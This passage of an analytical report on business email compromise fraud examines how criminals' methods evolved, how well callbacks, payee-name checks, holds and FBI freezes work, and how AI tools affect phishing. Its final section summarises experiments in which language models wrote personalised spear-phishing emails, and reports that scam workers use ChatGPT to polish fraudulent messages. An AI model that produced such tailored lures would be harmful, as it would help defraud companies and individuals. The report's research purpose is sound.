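| Fewer faked executives, more false invoices | 2017–2018 | Making the request | Control: warnings to staff, 2014–2015 | About 3 years |
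| Gift cards | March to August 2018 | Transfer; taking the money out | Opening: other scammers' growing use since 2015 | Up to 3 years |
| Payroll diversion by email | 2018–2019 | Making the request | Opening: prepaid cards and earlier payroll thefts | Several years |
| Cryptocurrency and payment-processor accounts | 2018–2023 | Taking the money out | Opening: exchanges; perhaps also FBI freezes from February 2018 | Under 1 year after the first freezes |
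| Online meetings | 2019–2021 | Passing the payer's checks | Opening: remote work from March 2020 | Under 2 years |
| Calls confirming a false change | By July 2018 | Passing the payer's checks | Control: callback advice, 2015 | About 3 years |
| Imitated phone numbers | 2022 | Passing the payer's checks | Control: callback advice, 2015 | About 7 years |

These lags are rough. They end when the FBI described a method, which may be long after criminals began using it. The lags for controls start when the FBI gave its advice, which may be long before most companies followed it.

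### Did the controls cause the changes?

In 2022 the FBI wrote that BEC had evolved as criminals became more sophisticated and companies put preventive measures in place. Another explanation is that criminals were following new opportunities and would have changed methods anyway. If controls drove a change, the old method should decline as the new one grows, and the new one should get around the control in question. When criminals are following a new opportunity, the old method can continue unaffected, and the new one will often appear in other kinds of fraud too.

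The best evidence for the effect of controls is in FinCEN's *Manufacturing and Construction Top Targets for Business Email Compromise* (2019). FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, sampled the suspicious activity reports that banks must file. Criminals impersonated executives in 33% of sampled BEC incidents in 2017 and 12% in 2018, a drop FinCEN attributed to growing awareness. The share using false supplier or client invoices rose from 30% to 39%. Banks filed a little over 11,000 BEC reports in 2017 and almost 14,000 in 2018. Applying the sampled shares to these totals gives a fall in executive impersonation from about 3,600 cases to 1,700, and a rise in false invoices from about 3,300 to 5,500.

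In the 2018 sample, FinCEN added a separate category for impersonation of outsiders, mostly estate agents, which made up 20% of incidents. Excluding that category raises the share of executive impersonation that year only to 15%, so the decline is real.

Criminals may also have switched because false invoices brought in more money, an average of $125,439 in the 2017 sample against $50,373 for a faked executive. That doesn't explain the timing well, because they could have used supplier fraud from the start. The change in victims also fits the awareness explanation. Financial firms, where half of the 2017 cases involved a faked chief executive or president, fell from 16% of targets to 9%, while commercial services, which include landscapers and restaurants, rose from 6% to 18%. But nobody measured which of these firms had trained their staff, so the evidence that controls caused the switch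 remains circumstantial.

The false confirming calls are harder to explain unless attackers were responding to controls. Caller ID could be faked well before 2022, so a new technical opportunity does not explain the timing, and the calls serve only to satisfy payers who check. The W-2 requests also fit this explanation, since they worked on companies that had learned to stop false wires, although tax season also provided an opportunity.

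Criminals seem much more likely to have taken up gift cards as a new opportunity than as a response to defences. A Federal Trade Commission alert, *Scammers demand gift cards* (Miranda, 2018), reported a 270% rise since 2015 in scammers of all kinds demanding them, including those who target individuals and so face no company controls. *Gift Card Scams* (2019), from the water utilities' security group WaterISAC, noted that the cards were not replacing wire and ACH fraud. The surge began a month after the FBI set up its team for freezing stolen funds, but criminals could hardly have felt the team's effect so quickly, and a $900 gift card is a poor substitute for a wire transfer.

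The evidence is mixed on whether criminals moved to American receiving accounts in response to controls. FinCEN suggested in 2019 that criminals wanted payments to look normal for companies that rarely send money abroad, or that a programme for recovering international transfers was succeeding. Either would be a response to controls. But the FBI's freezing team initially worked on domestic transfers, which should have pushed criminals towards foreign accounts, and the US share rose anyway. New exchanges and payment processors probably mattered more than controls.

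Controls therefore seem to have shaped whom criminals impersonate and how they get past a suspicious payer. New opportunities did more than controls to determine which victims they choose and how they take the money out. Both contributed to the use of online meetings, because remote work created the opportunity and criminals posing as the boss reassured employees who might have asked for confirmation.

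### What arrests did to the volume

Large police operations have had little visible effect on the number of BEC complaints. In June 2018 the Justice Department announced an international operation with 74 arrests (news linked in Dissent's *FBI PSA*, 2018). Complaints numbered 15,690 in 2017, according to eWeek's *FBI Internet Crime Center Reports $2.7B in 2018 Fraud*, and rose by 30% in 2018 and another 17% in 2019. A second sweep in September 2019 brought 281 arrests, according to Content Engine's *Companies Beware; Business Email Scams Utilize Gift Cards*. Complaints fell by 19% in 2020 and did not pass their 2019 level again until 2025.

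The sweep may have contributed to that drop, but the pandemic disrupted business in the same year, and yearly figures can't separate the two effects. Reported losses still rose by 5%, so if the arrests did prevent a fifth of the complaints, they prevented those with smaller losses.

Arrests have so little effect on the total partly because each ring accounts for a small share of it. The ring described earlier, which stole more than $38 million, took the equivalent of 1.2% of the losses reported for 2025. The national total commonly moves by 5% or 10% in a year, so removing even a ring that size would not visibly change it.

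Call-centre fraud offers a longer test with a similar result. Since 2022 American and Indian police have made more than 475 arrests in 27 joint operations. Complaints about tech support fraud and government impersonation, the two types the FBI links to call centres, still rose by 55% between 2023 and 2025, from 51,750 to 80,218. The arrests may have helped even so, because police concentrate on crimes that are growing, and complaints might otherwise have risen faster.

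Shutting receiving accounts may reduce fraud more than arresting the people who write the emails. In March 2025 the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a Missouri home buyer. The next month a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. The bank recognised the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money. The criminals probably had few other accounts ready, since they were still using a frozen one for a payment that large. But the FBI described in 2018 how rings replace closed accounts, by telling the same romance-scam victim to open another or by grooming a new victim.

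### Regularities for the forecast

The best-supported pattern is that attackers add new methods while continuing to use old ones. Supplier fraud was among the earliest complaints, came back strongly in 2016, and was the most common method in the bank reports by 2018. Executive impersonation declined but still made up one in eight of the sampled incidents. Forecasters should therefore add AI-assisted fraud to the existing kinds rather than assume it will replace them.

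New variants also tend to cause small dollar losses in their first few years. Published figures show this for gift cards, payroll diversion and cryptocurrency. Fraud on house purchases is the exception, with losses that grew 25-fold between 2015 and 2017 and reached nearly a fifth of all BEC losses in 2018. House purchases differed from the other targets because they offered a supply of large payments by people with little practice in checking them. A forecast that a new AI method will grow as fast should identify a similar supply of payments.

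Criminals have usually tried a way of taking the money out in other frauds before using it in BEC, as they did with gift cards, prepaid-card payroll theft and cryptocurrency. Three cases are not many, but they are a good reason to watch scams against individuals for early signs of new methods.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Criminals seem to exploit some openings within two years but take three years or more to defeat an established check such as a callback. Those figures depend on when the FBI noticed each method, and only the decline in executive impersonation has before-and-after measurements. The longer delay was presumably due in part to a shortage of people who could hold a convincing phone conversation in English. Synthetic voices could remove that shortage, so a forecaster should treat three years as the slow end of the range for the next change.

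Arrests are the least useful guide for forecasting. Forecasters have no good reason to lower their estimate of the national total after a large sweep, but the yearly figures are too coarse to rule out an effect of several percent.

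## How well callbacks, holds and recovery have worked

Criminals gave up some methods after payers learned to recognise them, but that doesn't show how many payments any one control has stopped. Measuring that requires comparing payers who used the control with similar payers who didn't, or the same payers before and after they adopted it. Such comparisons are rare for payment diversion, and they cover bank and police controls much better than controls inside the paying company.

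A fraudulent request meets the controls in roughly this order.

| Control | When it acts | Effect in the loss formula | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email authentication | A message arrives | Fewer attempts reach staff | Lookalike addresses and hijacked mailboxes |
| Login protection | A criminal tries to enter a mailbox or payment system | Fewer attempts based on real invoices | Requests from outside the mailbox |
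| Staff training | An employee reads the request | Lower success rate | Requests that look ordinary |
| Callback verification | Before the payer accepts new bank details | Lower success rate | A false number already in the payer's records |
| Second approval | Before the payment leaves | Lower success rate | Evidence that deceives both approvers |
| Payee-name check | The payer enters the account | Lower success rate | Accounts opened in a matching name |
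| Payment hold | Before money leaves, or before the recipient can use it | Lower success rate or higher recovery rate | Fraud that nobody notices during the delay |
| Freezing and recall | After the payment | Higher recovery rate | Money that has already moved on |

### Mailboxes and staff

Email authentication lets a mail system check whether a message came from the domain in the sender's address. The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and a key for verifying a digital signature on each message. The owner can also ask other systems to reject messages that fail. Rejecting them stops a criminal from putting a supplier's exact address on an email, but not from registering a domain with one letter changed, as Adebiyi did. Messages from that domain can pass every check because the criminal owns it, and so can messages from a hijacked mailbox. The FBI does not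 publish how many BEC cases involve each kind of address, so nobody can work out from its record how many losses authentication has prevented.

Login protection usually means multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft compared business accounts with and without it and estimated that it cut the risk of a takeover by more than 99%. However, they counted hijacked accounts, not stolen payments, and a criminal who never enters the mailbox can still write to the payer from a lookalike address. For BEC, multi-factor authentication probably reduces the number of requests that mention a real invoice just before it falls due.

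In its report for 2022, the FBI cited the growing spoofing of phone numbers as a reason to use multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication protects logins, but it doesn't stop a payer from sending money once a caller has persuaded them to.

Training has been tested more rigorously than most controls, with discouraging results. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. But the experiment mostly measured whether people clicked on links, and a fraudulent request to change bank details may not contain a link. FinCEN found that impersonation of executives declined between 2017 and 2018, which suggests that staff can learn to recognise a particular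 trick, even if general vigilance is hard to teach.

### Callbacks and second approvals

A callback lowers the fraud's success rate because the payer usually learns within minutes whether the supplier has changed banks. There is no reliable public figure for how often this works, since a fraud stopped by a phone call rarely produces a complaint. Insurers are better placed to measure the effect because many make a callback a condition of paying a claim for this kind of fraud, but they would also need to know how many policyholders received a false request, phoned and lost nothing. Surveys can establish whether a company has a callback policy, but an employee may not have followed it when a false request arrived.

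The evidence on callbacks is indirect. Studco and the Ohio railway customer didn't phone and lost their money, but courts rarely hear from companies that did phone. Fewer house buyers complained to the FBI after title companies began verifying changes, although the total loss didn't fall. This evidence is consistent with callbacks working well, but we can't calculate a success rate from it.

A company can also overestimate its own protection. Suppose it processes 1,000 changes of bank details a year, ten of them false, and its staff make the callback for about 95% of all changes. If they skip calls at random, the company will accept one false change every two years on average. If urgency or a plea for secrecy persuades them to skip the call for three of the ten false requests, it will accept three a year, and an audit would still find compliance close to 95%. The company's protection depends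 on how often staff call about the false requests, which nobody can observe until the losses appear.

Second approval, in which one employee prepares a payment and another releases it, lowers the success rate of fraud only if the second person checks something the first did not. In early 2025 a criminal posed as an employee of a contractor for the City of Portland, Oregon, got into a payment system and changed the contractor's bank details, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025). An approver who compared the later payment with those details would have found that they matched. A second approval for the change of details would have been more likely to expose the fraud, especially if the approver had phoned the contractor.

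No published comparison isolates the effect of second approval on BEC. Frauds against individuals have grown faster, but that comparison is too loose to show the effect.

### Checking the name on the account

Britain's largest banks introduced a payee-name check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. The payer types a name and account number and sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match the account, but can still pay despite a warning. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. American banks have no general equivalent.

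A name check should work best against redirected payments, because the account doesn't belong to the person the payer means to pay. It should do much less against purchase or investment scams, in which the victim means to pay the account holder but is wrong about what the payment will buy.

British losses have changed in line with this. Redirection fraud, which covers false invoices, faked chief executives and criminals who impersonate banks or the police, made up more than half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020. By 2025 its share was under a quarter (Payment Expert, 2026). The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, puts losses from all three kinds at their lowest since comparable records began in 2020.

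Redirection losses fell in pounds as well as in share. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* gives total APP losses of £576.4 million for 2025, up 19%. Purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams accounted for £437 million of that, up 35%. The remainder, about £139 million, was redirection. The growth rates imply about £160 million for 2024, so redirection losses fell by roughly an eighth.

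That doesn't prove that the name check caused the fall. UK Finance credits banks' investment in prevention and customer education in general. It also campaigns for technology and telecoms companies to pay part of the cost of fraud, so it has an interest in contrasting scams that banks have reduced with those that start online. Many of the redirection victims were individuals, and a criminal who stays on the phone can persuade a frightened customer to ignore a warning.

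Reported BEC losses in the United States rose by 10% in 2025 while British redirection losses fell, yet investment fraud grew quickly in both countries, by 32% in the FBI's figures and 40% in the British ones. Britain's investment fraud therefore probably did not grow mainly because its banks had driven criminals away from invoices. The comparison is rough, because the two countries collect their figures differently.

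The European checks are too recent to judge. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers a year when the check was compulsory for less than three months. The number of fraudulent payments hardly changed, so the average loss per payment must have risen by about a quarter.

### Britain's reimbursement rule and longer holds

Britain's reimbursement rule of October 2024 splits the cost of each refund equally between the sending and receiving firms. It covers domestic transfers by individuals, very small businesses and charities, so it excludes most companies that pay large invoices.

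Reimbursement does not raise the recovery rate in the loss formula, because the thief keeps the money and the two firms bear the loss. But it could lower the success rate by giving firms a financial reason to block suspicious payments and close receiving accounts. The new liability mattered most for receiving firms, which had had little to lose when a thief used one of their accounts.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The evaluation used data, surveys and interviews from payment firms, and counted each scam in the month it happened. In the rule's first year, monthly losses through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for near-instant transfers, were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month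 to 35,000, although small scams increased again in the spring and summer of 2025. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention and administration.

Frontier had no control group because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence that the rule helped is that losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most to gain from improving. But firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have had a better year anyway, which could explain some of that pattern.

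Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that APP losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, months before the rule took effect. Frontier treats that period as a transition because the regulator had published the final rule in December 2023 and firms may have prepared early. That is plausible, but losses might also have fallen without the rule.

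Two other controls expanded in the same month, October 2024. A change in the law let British banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and Confirmation of Payee became compulsory for many smaller firms by the end of the month. The 21% is therefore best read as an estimate of the combined effect of all these changes. The PSR attributes the whole £73 million to its policy, but its consultants at Frontier conclude only that the rule caused at least part of the fall.

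No figures isolate the effect of the longer holds, but some exist for an older, simpler kind of delay. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded call the police before completing the transaction. UK Finance counts 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and £58.8 million in prevented losses, or about £4,900 a call. Hardly any comparable records exist for callbacks. The total is accurate only if every customer would otherwise have lost the money, and these branch checks don't cover payments that finance departments make online.

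### Whether British fraud fell or moved

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in APP losses for 2025, which seems to contradict Frontier's result, but the two organisations date cases differently. UK Finance counts a scam in the year the bank closed the claim, and victims of investment fraud may take a long time to realise they were defrauded, so many investment cases in its 2025 total probably began before the rule. Victims discover redirected invoices sooner, when the real supplier asks for its money, so this delay affects the fall in redirection losses much less.

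Some fraud may still have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that scam losses through international payments, which the rule excludes, rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024. That increase is a third of Frontier's estimate of the yearly saving. But the rule was in force for only the last three months of 2024, so criminals would have had to start moving before it took effect. They may have done so if banks were already tightening their checks on domestic transfers.

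Criminals also choose where to receive money. In Plenitude's summary of the regulator's data, smaller payment firms had a fraud rate by value 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups. If only the big banks adopted a control, criminals could still use accounts at smaller firms, which is a good argument for making receiving firms liable whatever their size.

Executives of BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, write in the UK Finance report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. If that was typical of the country, the loss per attempt fell by about a quarter, since APP losses rose by only 19%. Banks may have stopped a larger share of attempts, or criminals may have made more low-quality ones.

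The British evidence has a more basic limit for business payments, because the evaluation mainly describes small payments by individuals. Its results may not carry over to a million-pound invoice. Frontier notes that Faster Payments carried almost half a million scams in 2025, with losses of £460.9 million, or about £1,000 each. CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments, carried fewer than 200, with losses of £17.6 million, or at least £88,000 each on average.

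The rule's coverage may change. According to the PSR (2026), firms returned £316 million, or 88% of eligible losses, in the 18 months to March 2026, and rejected 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. Frontier's figure is 65% because it includes losses that the rule excludes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026 to address such inconsistencies.

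### New monitoring duties in the United States

New duties from Nacha, which writes the rules for American ACH transfers, took effect in two stages, in March and June 2026. Companies and banks that send ACH payments must have procedures reasonably designed to identify payments that result from fraud, including those that a criminal has tricked the payer into authorising. Receiving banks must have procedures for spotting suspicious incoming credits. Nacha (2025) said the aim was to reduce successful frauds and improve recovery afterwards.

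The receiving bank's duty addresses the weakness in the Studco case, where flags went unread. A bank can concentrate on riskier payments, such as a large business credit to a new personal account, and the duty doesn't oblige it to compare every name with its account number or to refund the victim. In the loss formula, monitoring by the sender should lower the success rate, and monitoring by the receiver should raise the recovery rate if the bank acts before the thief withdraws the money.

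Nobody can yet say whether Nacha's rules work. The FBI has not published losses for 2026, and its chart of payment methods combines ACH with wire transfers, which the rules don't cover. If criminals respond by asking for wires instead, BEC losses could stay the same while ACH fraud falls. A fair test would need separate figures for ACH and wire fraud.

### How the FBI freezes money

The Financial Fraud Kill Chain begins when the victim asks its own bank to recall the payment and issue a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns the money. The victim also files a complaint with IC3 that includes the account details. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team checks the complaint and asks a contact at the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to another bank and the receiving bank identifies that bank, the team sends a request there too.

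Recovering a transfer sent abroad takes more steps. The team passes suitable complaints to FinCEN and to FBI staff at American embassies, and FinCEN then contacts its counterpart in the receiving country, according to the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*. In 2019 the process covered only wires of at least $50,000 sent in the previous 72 hours, and only if the victim's bank had sent a recall notice, according to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019) from ALTA, the trade association for title insurers. FinCEN (2026) still says the chance of success is best within 72 hours.

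The FBI's *2019 IC3 Report* gave the team's success rate in its first full year as 79% of reported losses. The FBI's *2020 IC3 Report* gave nearly 82% for the next year, and The Record's *FBI cybercrime losses exceeded $4.2 billion in 2020* gives the number of incidents. The FBI's *2021 IC3 Report* and later editions continue the series. The last column below divides the frozen money by all reported BEC losses for the year. From 2023 this share is an upper limit because some of the frozen money came from other crimes, and the same may be true of 2020.

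| Year | Incidents | Money in those incidents | Frozen | Share frozen | Frozen as a share of all BEC losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,303 | $462 million | $380 million | 82% | up to 20% |
| 2021 | 1,726 | $443 million | $329 million | 74% | 14% |
| 2022 | 2,838 | $591 million | $433 million | 73% | 16% |
| 2023 | 3,008 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% | up to 18% |
| 2024 | 3,020 | $848 million | $562 million | 66% | up to 20% |
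| 2025 | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% | up to 22% |

The 58% applies only to incidents in which the team sent a request, so it is not the chance that a BEC victim gets help. In 2021 and 2022, when the FBI counted only BEC cases, such incidents made up 9% and 13% of all BEC complaints. The other victims may have complained too late, lost too little or left out the bank details.

Since 2021, the share of money frozen per incident has fallen, but the share of all BEC losses frozen has probably risen because the team handles many more cases. The last column is the better guide to the recovery rate in the loss formula, since that rate applies to all the money paid.

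### Why the frozen share fell

The FBI added international transfers in April 2024, which lowered the overall share of money frozen. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team froze $507 million out of $833 million in transfers within the United States in 2025, or 61%. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves $172 million out of $331 million for international transfers, or 52%. The 71% for 2023 covered only domestic transfers, so the domestic share fell by about 10 points between 2023 and 2025, compared with nearly 13 points in the published series. Adding international transfers therefore explains only about a fifth of the published decline.

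Other types of fraud explain some of the rest. Most cases used to be BEC, but in 2025 the FBI saw more tech support fraud and more account takeovers, in which a criminal gets into the victim's bank account and sends the money out. One takeover can involve 50 or more ACH payments sent at once to accounts at many banks, so the team has far more accounts to chase than after a single wire.

The FBI doesn't publish the share of money frozen for each type of fraud, but its figures for older victims give a rough idea. The team froze 50% of the money in cases involving people aged 60 and over, which were mostly tech support fraud and account takeovers. If the rate had stayed at 71% for BEC cases and was 50% for all other cases, those other cases would have to make up almost half of the money in domestic cases, or about $400 million, for the average to fall to 61%. Older victims' cases came to only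 $65 million. Younger people and companies also suffer these frauds, so the mix could have changed that much, but the change probably explains only part of the decline.

Cases involving organisations in critical sectors such as energy and health care provide another check, because these organisations are unlikely to fall for many tech support scams. The team still froze only 56% of the money in those cases. That figure includes international transfers, and there is no matching figure for earlier years.

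The frozen share fell from 82% in 2020 to 74% in 2021 and 73% in 2022, when the FBI was describing its cases as domestic BEC, so neither change in coverage can explain the drop. Criminals may have started moving money faster. The Record reported in 2021 that thieves were immediately sending stolen money from bank accounts into cryptocurrency to get around the banks' recovery procedures. The team also handled three times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2020, and the extra ones may have included more late reports. Publishing the frozen share by hours between payment and complaint would help separate these explanations.

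Single large cases also change the percentages slightly. Without the $50 million New York theft, nearly all of which banks froze, the 2023 share would have been 70% instead of 71%.

### Frozen money and returned money

A freeze stops the thief from withdrawing the money but doesn't return it to the victim. Other victims may claim part of the same account, or a foreign court may have to release the funds. FinCEN's programme for transfers abroad has stopped $1.8 billion since 2015 and recovered just over $1 billion, or about 56%. Since January 2025 it has stopped $268.2 million and recovered $157.3 million, or 59%. Delay can't be the main reason that some of the stopped money isn't recovered, because the recovery rate is no higher in the longer record, which has had years to settle.

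Domestic freezes probably lead to repayment more often. In March 2024 a group of property buyers sent $956,342 to a thief and realised the mistake two days later. The bank stopped the payment and returned all but about $1,300, according to the FBI. A Connecticut buyer who also noticed after two days got back $425,000 of $426,000 in 2023. These cases show that recovery is possible after a two-day delay, but the FBI chooses which cases to describe, so they may not be typical. In a Singapore case later in 2024, thieves sent part of a $6.7 million payment on to Spain and China as soon as it arrived, and the bank could freeze only $5.1 million.

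Even a successful recovery can come too late to help an organisation that needs the money for next month's wages. The Department of Justice describes a Massachusetts workers' union that lost $6.4 million in January 2023, after an email that appeared to come from its investment manager. Prosecutors filed a civil claim to the traceable money in June 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2025) announced in March 2025, more than two years after the theft, that a court had granted it $5.3 million.

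For BEC as a whole, a recovery rate of 10% to 20% is a reasonable starting estimate. The upper end assumes that most of the frozen money goes back to victims. The lower end applies something like FinCEN's ratio to the 16% frozen in 2022, the last year in which the series covered BEC alone. Recalls that banks make without the FBI would add to both figures, but nobody publishes their total.

### The Oregon account

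The Portland fraud shows how a freeze for one victim can protect another. The city's money went to an account that a bank had frozen in March 2025 at the request of the FBI's team after the Missouri home buyer's complaint. The account's owner was also a victim. Somebody had tricked them with an overpayment scam and told them to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The team asked for a freeze in Hong Kong too.

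When the FBI's Portland office reported the city's loss of more than $6 million in April, the team found the account number in its earlier requests. According to the FBI, the receiving bank alerted the city's bank, which recalled the wire.

Federal prosecutors describe the recovery differently. They say the FBI obtained a warrant on April 16th and seized the $6,748,680 still in the account, and that they then asked a court for ownership of the money so they could return it. The two versions may describe successive steps, since a recall request doesn't by itself oblige a bank to give the money back. The city had told police about the diverted payment in March, so the money probably reached the account around the time of the freeze, not weeks later. The thieves may therefore not have known the account was useless when they directed the payment there.

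The search worked because the team had kept the account numbers from earlier requests. Each time thieves reuse an account, a bank gets another chance to recognise it. If a bank could check new payees against such a list before sending money, this would lower the thieves' success rate as well as raise the recovery rate. We can't tell from one case how often it would help.

### Instant payments

An instant payment gives the recipient usable money within seconds, at any hour, and the sender usually can't cancel it. Britain has had such a system since 2008. Euro area banks have had to let customers both send and receive instant transfers since October 2025. The two American networks now accept payments of up to $10 million, which is enough for almost any invoice.

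The move to instant payments matters less for wires than for ACH transfers. An American wire often arrives within hours, so a thief who is watching the account can already move the money the same day. An ordinary ACH payment may take until the next business day, which gives a clerk another morning to notice a mistake. Instant payments remove that delay, along with the delays over nights and weekends. The thief's onward transfers are just as fast, while the FBI's team has to contact each bank in turn.

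In practice, the time for recalling a payment shrinks to however long the thief takes to withdraw the money, so checks that used to happen after payment have to happen before it. The European law that requires ten-second transfers also requires a name check first, and Britain's longer holds let a bank delay a payment that looks suspicious. Both safeguards depend on a warning sign when the payment is made, and a false invoice for the usual amount may not give one if the account name matches.

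A shift to instant payments should have a modest effect on total losses, because victims recover so little already. Suppose the recovery rate for BEC is 15%, a fifth of the money moves to instant payments, and victims recover none of that fifth. The overall recovery rate would fall to 12%, and losses after recovery would rise by about 3.5%. If every payment became instant and nobody recovered anything, those losses would rise by about 18%. A single victim could lose far more from the change. The buyers who noticed their mistake after two days got almost everything back because the money was still in the account.

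## Estimating what AI agents change in the number and quality of attempts

AI agents could help criminals choose whom to write to and what to say, whereas faster payments mostly help them after a victim has agreed to pay. The effect of AI agents should therefore appear in the number of attempts and in the success rate. The only official count of AI's part in BEC is still the FBI's, which recorded 135 complaints for 2025, about 0.5% of that year's BEC complaints. The mean loss in those complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole.

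### Why 135 is a minimum

The FBI first recorded the AI label in 2025, so there is no trend to extend. The label also depends on what victims notice. Investment fraud victims mentioned AI in 6% of their complaints, eleven times as often as BEC victims. Part of the difference may be that criminals use AI more in investment fraud, but a fake celebrity video is also easier to recognise as AI than a well-written email about an invoice.

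The FBI compares the $632 million of investment losses that victims linked to AI with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The comparison alone can't prove this, since some investment scams presumably use no AI, but the conclusion is plausible and applies more strongly to BEC. A few victims may instead blame AI for an ordinary forgery. Such cases could inflate a count as small as 135, but they are unlikely to outnumber the cases in which nobody noticed the AI.

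Even a perfect count of AI cases would not measure AI's effect on losses, because it would include cases where a criminal used a chatbot to polish an email that would have worked anyway.

The high mean loss is weak evidence that AI makes thefts larger. If the 135 victims had lost the same average amount as other BEC victims, their losses would have totalled $16.6 million instead of $30.3 million. One theft of about $14 million would explain the difference, and some BEC thefts are much larger. Victims of large thefts are also more likely to pay for an investigation, which may be how they learn that the criminal used AI.

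### Which of the criminal's tasks get cheaper

Researching a target and writing to them now costs almost nothing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looked up university employees on the web and wrote each of them a tailored email. The system produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, at roughly three cents each. A senior researcher took seven minutes per email to do the same work by hand.

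Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that an expert spends 30 minutes on each spear phishing email (one aimed at a particular person), and that an automated one takes a minute of human time. Their software described the target accurately in 88% of cases.

Using language models to translate and polish messages is already routine in other kinds of fraud. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 people they interviewed from late 2024 onward said workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, rewrite rough drafts in the style of a wealthy professional, and suggest replies to victims' messages.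 The same help would let a BEC ring write to companies in languages nobody in the ring speaks.

Running whole conversations without a person was much less common. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described experiments such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because the labour of trafficked people was still cheaper than access to a model. Cost should matter less as models get cheaper, and it probably never mattered as much to BEC rings, which don't have hundreds of captive workers.

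An agent helps less with tasks that depend on access. It can read a stolen mailbox much faster than a person, but somebody still has to get into it. Emails written from public information can name the right executive and supplier, but they usually can't cite the invoice due on Friday. None of the experiments described below gave a model that kind of inside information, so their results apply best to requests from attackers who lack it.

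### Experiments with AI-written emails

The largest experiment on personalised emails took place at a German university with 7,741 employees. Czybik and colleagues sent some of them generic phishing emails and others personalised ones, written either by the team's software or by the researcher. Heiding and colleagues ran a trial with 101 volunteers. Both measured the share of recipients who clicked on a link.

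| Type of email | Czybik and colleagues: university staff | Heiding and colleagues: volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) | 12% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 54% |
| Personalised by AI, edited by people | – | 56% |
| Targeted, written by an expert | 24.2% | 54% |

The volunteers clicked far more often than the staff for reasons unrelated to the quality of the emails. They had signed up for a $5 reward, expected targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers where they studied or worked. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The staff figures are therefore closer to what a stranger's email would achieve at an organisation that trains its employees.

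The two experiments had different results on whether AI matches a human expert. At the university, the expert did 2.4 times as well as the software, but only 99 people received the expert's emails, so their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%. Among the volunteers, the two did equally well, but with about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points. Heiding and colleagues also gave the AI emails more personal detail than the expert's, which made the comparison uneven.

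The studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in 2024, while Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware because they assumed that a careful criminal would avoid commercial services. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the small models did. Current models should therefore do better than 10%, and the expert's 24% is a reasonable guess at how well they would do.

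AI personalisation increased clicks over generic phishing by less than the 2.7-fold that Czybik and colleagues report. Only people with some public information about them could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. When the researchers sent generic emails to a sample of people with public profiles, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group and the email. Compared with the middle of that range, AI personalisation slightly less than doubled the click rate. The people with the longest public profiles were the least likely to click on the emails written for them, apparently because the model paraphrased the details into something vaguer.

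Earlier studies are consistent with AI catching up with skilled writers. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails from GPT-4 with ones that people designed using psychological principles. According to Czybik and colleagues' review, up to 44% of the 112 participants clicked on the GPT-4 emails and up to 79% on the human ones. The same review describes two larger trials. In one, with about 9,100 people at a university, AI-written emails that seemed to come from a colleague worked as well as human-written ones. In the other, with 36,699 employees of several organisations, AI-written emails got more than 30% of recipients to click in some cases, particularly at smaller companies. The result for smaller companies matters for BEC because they are also less likely to have a second person approving payments.

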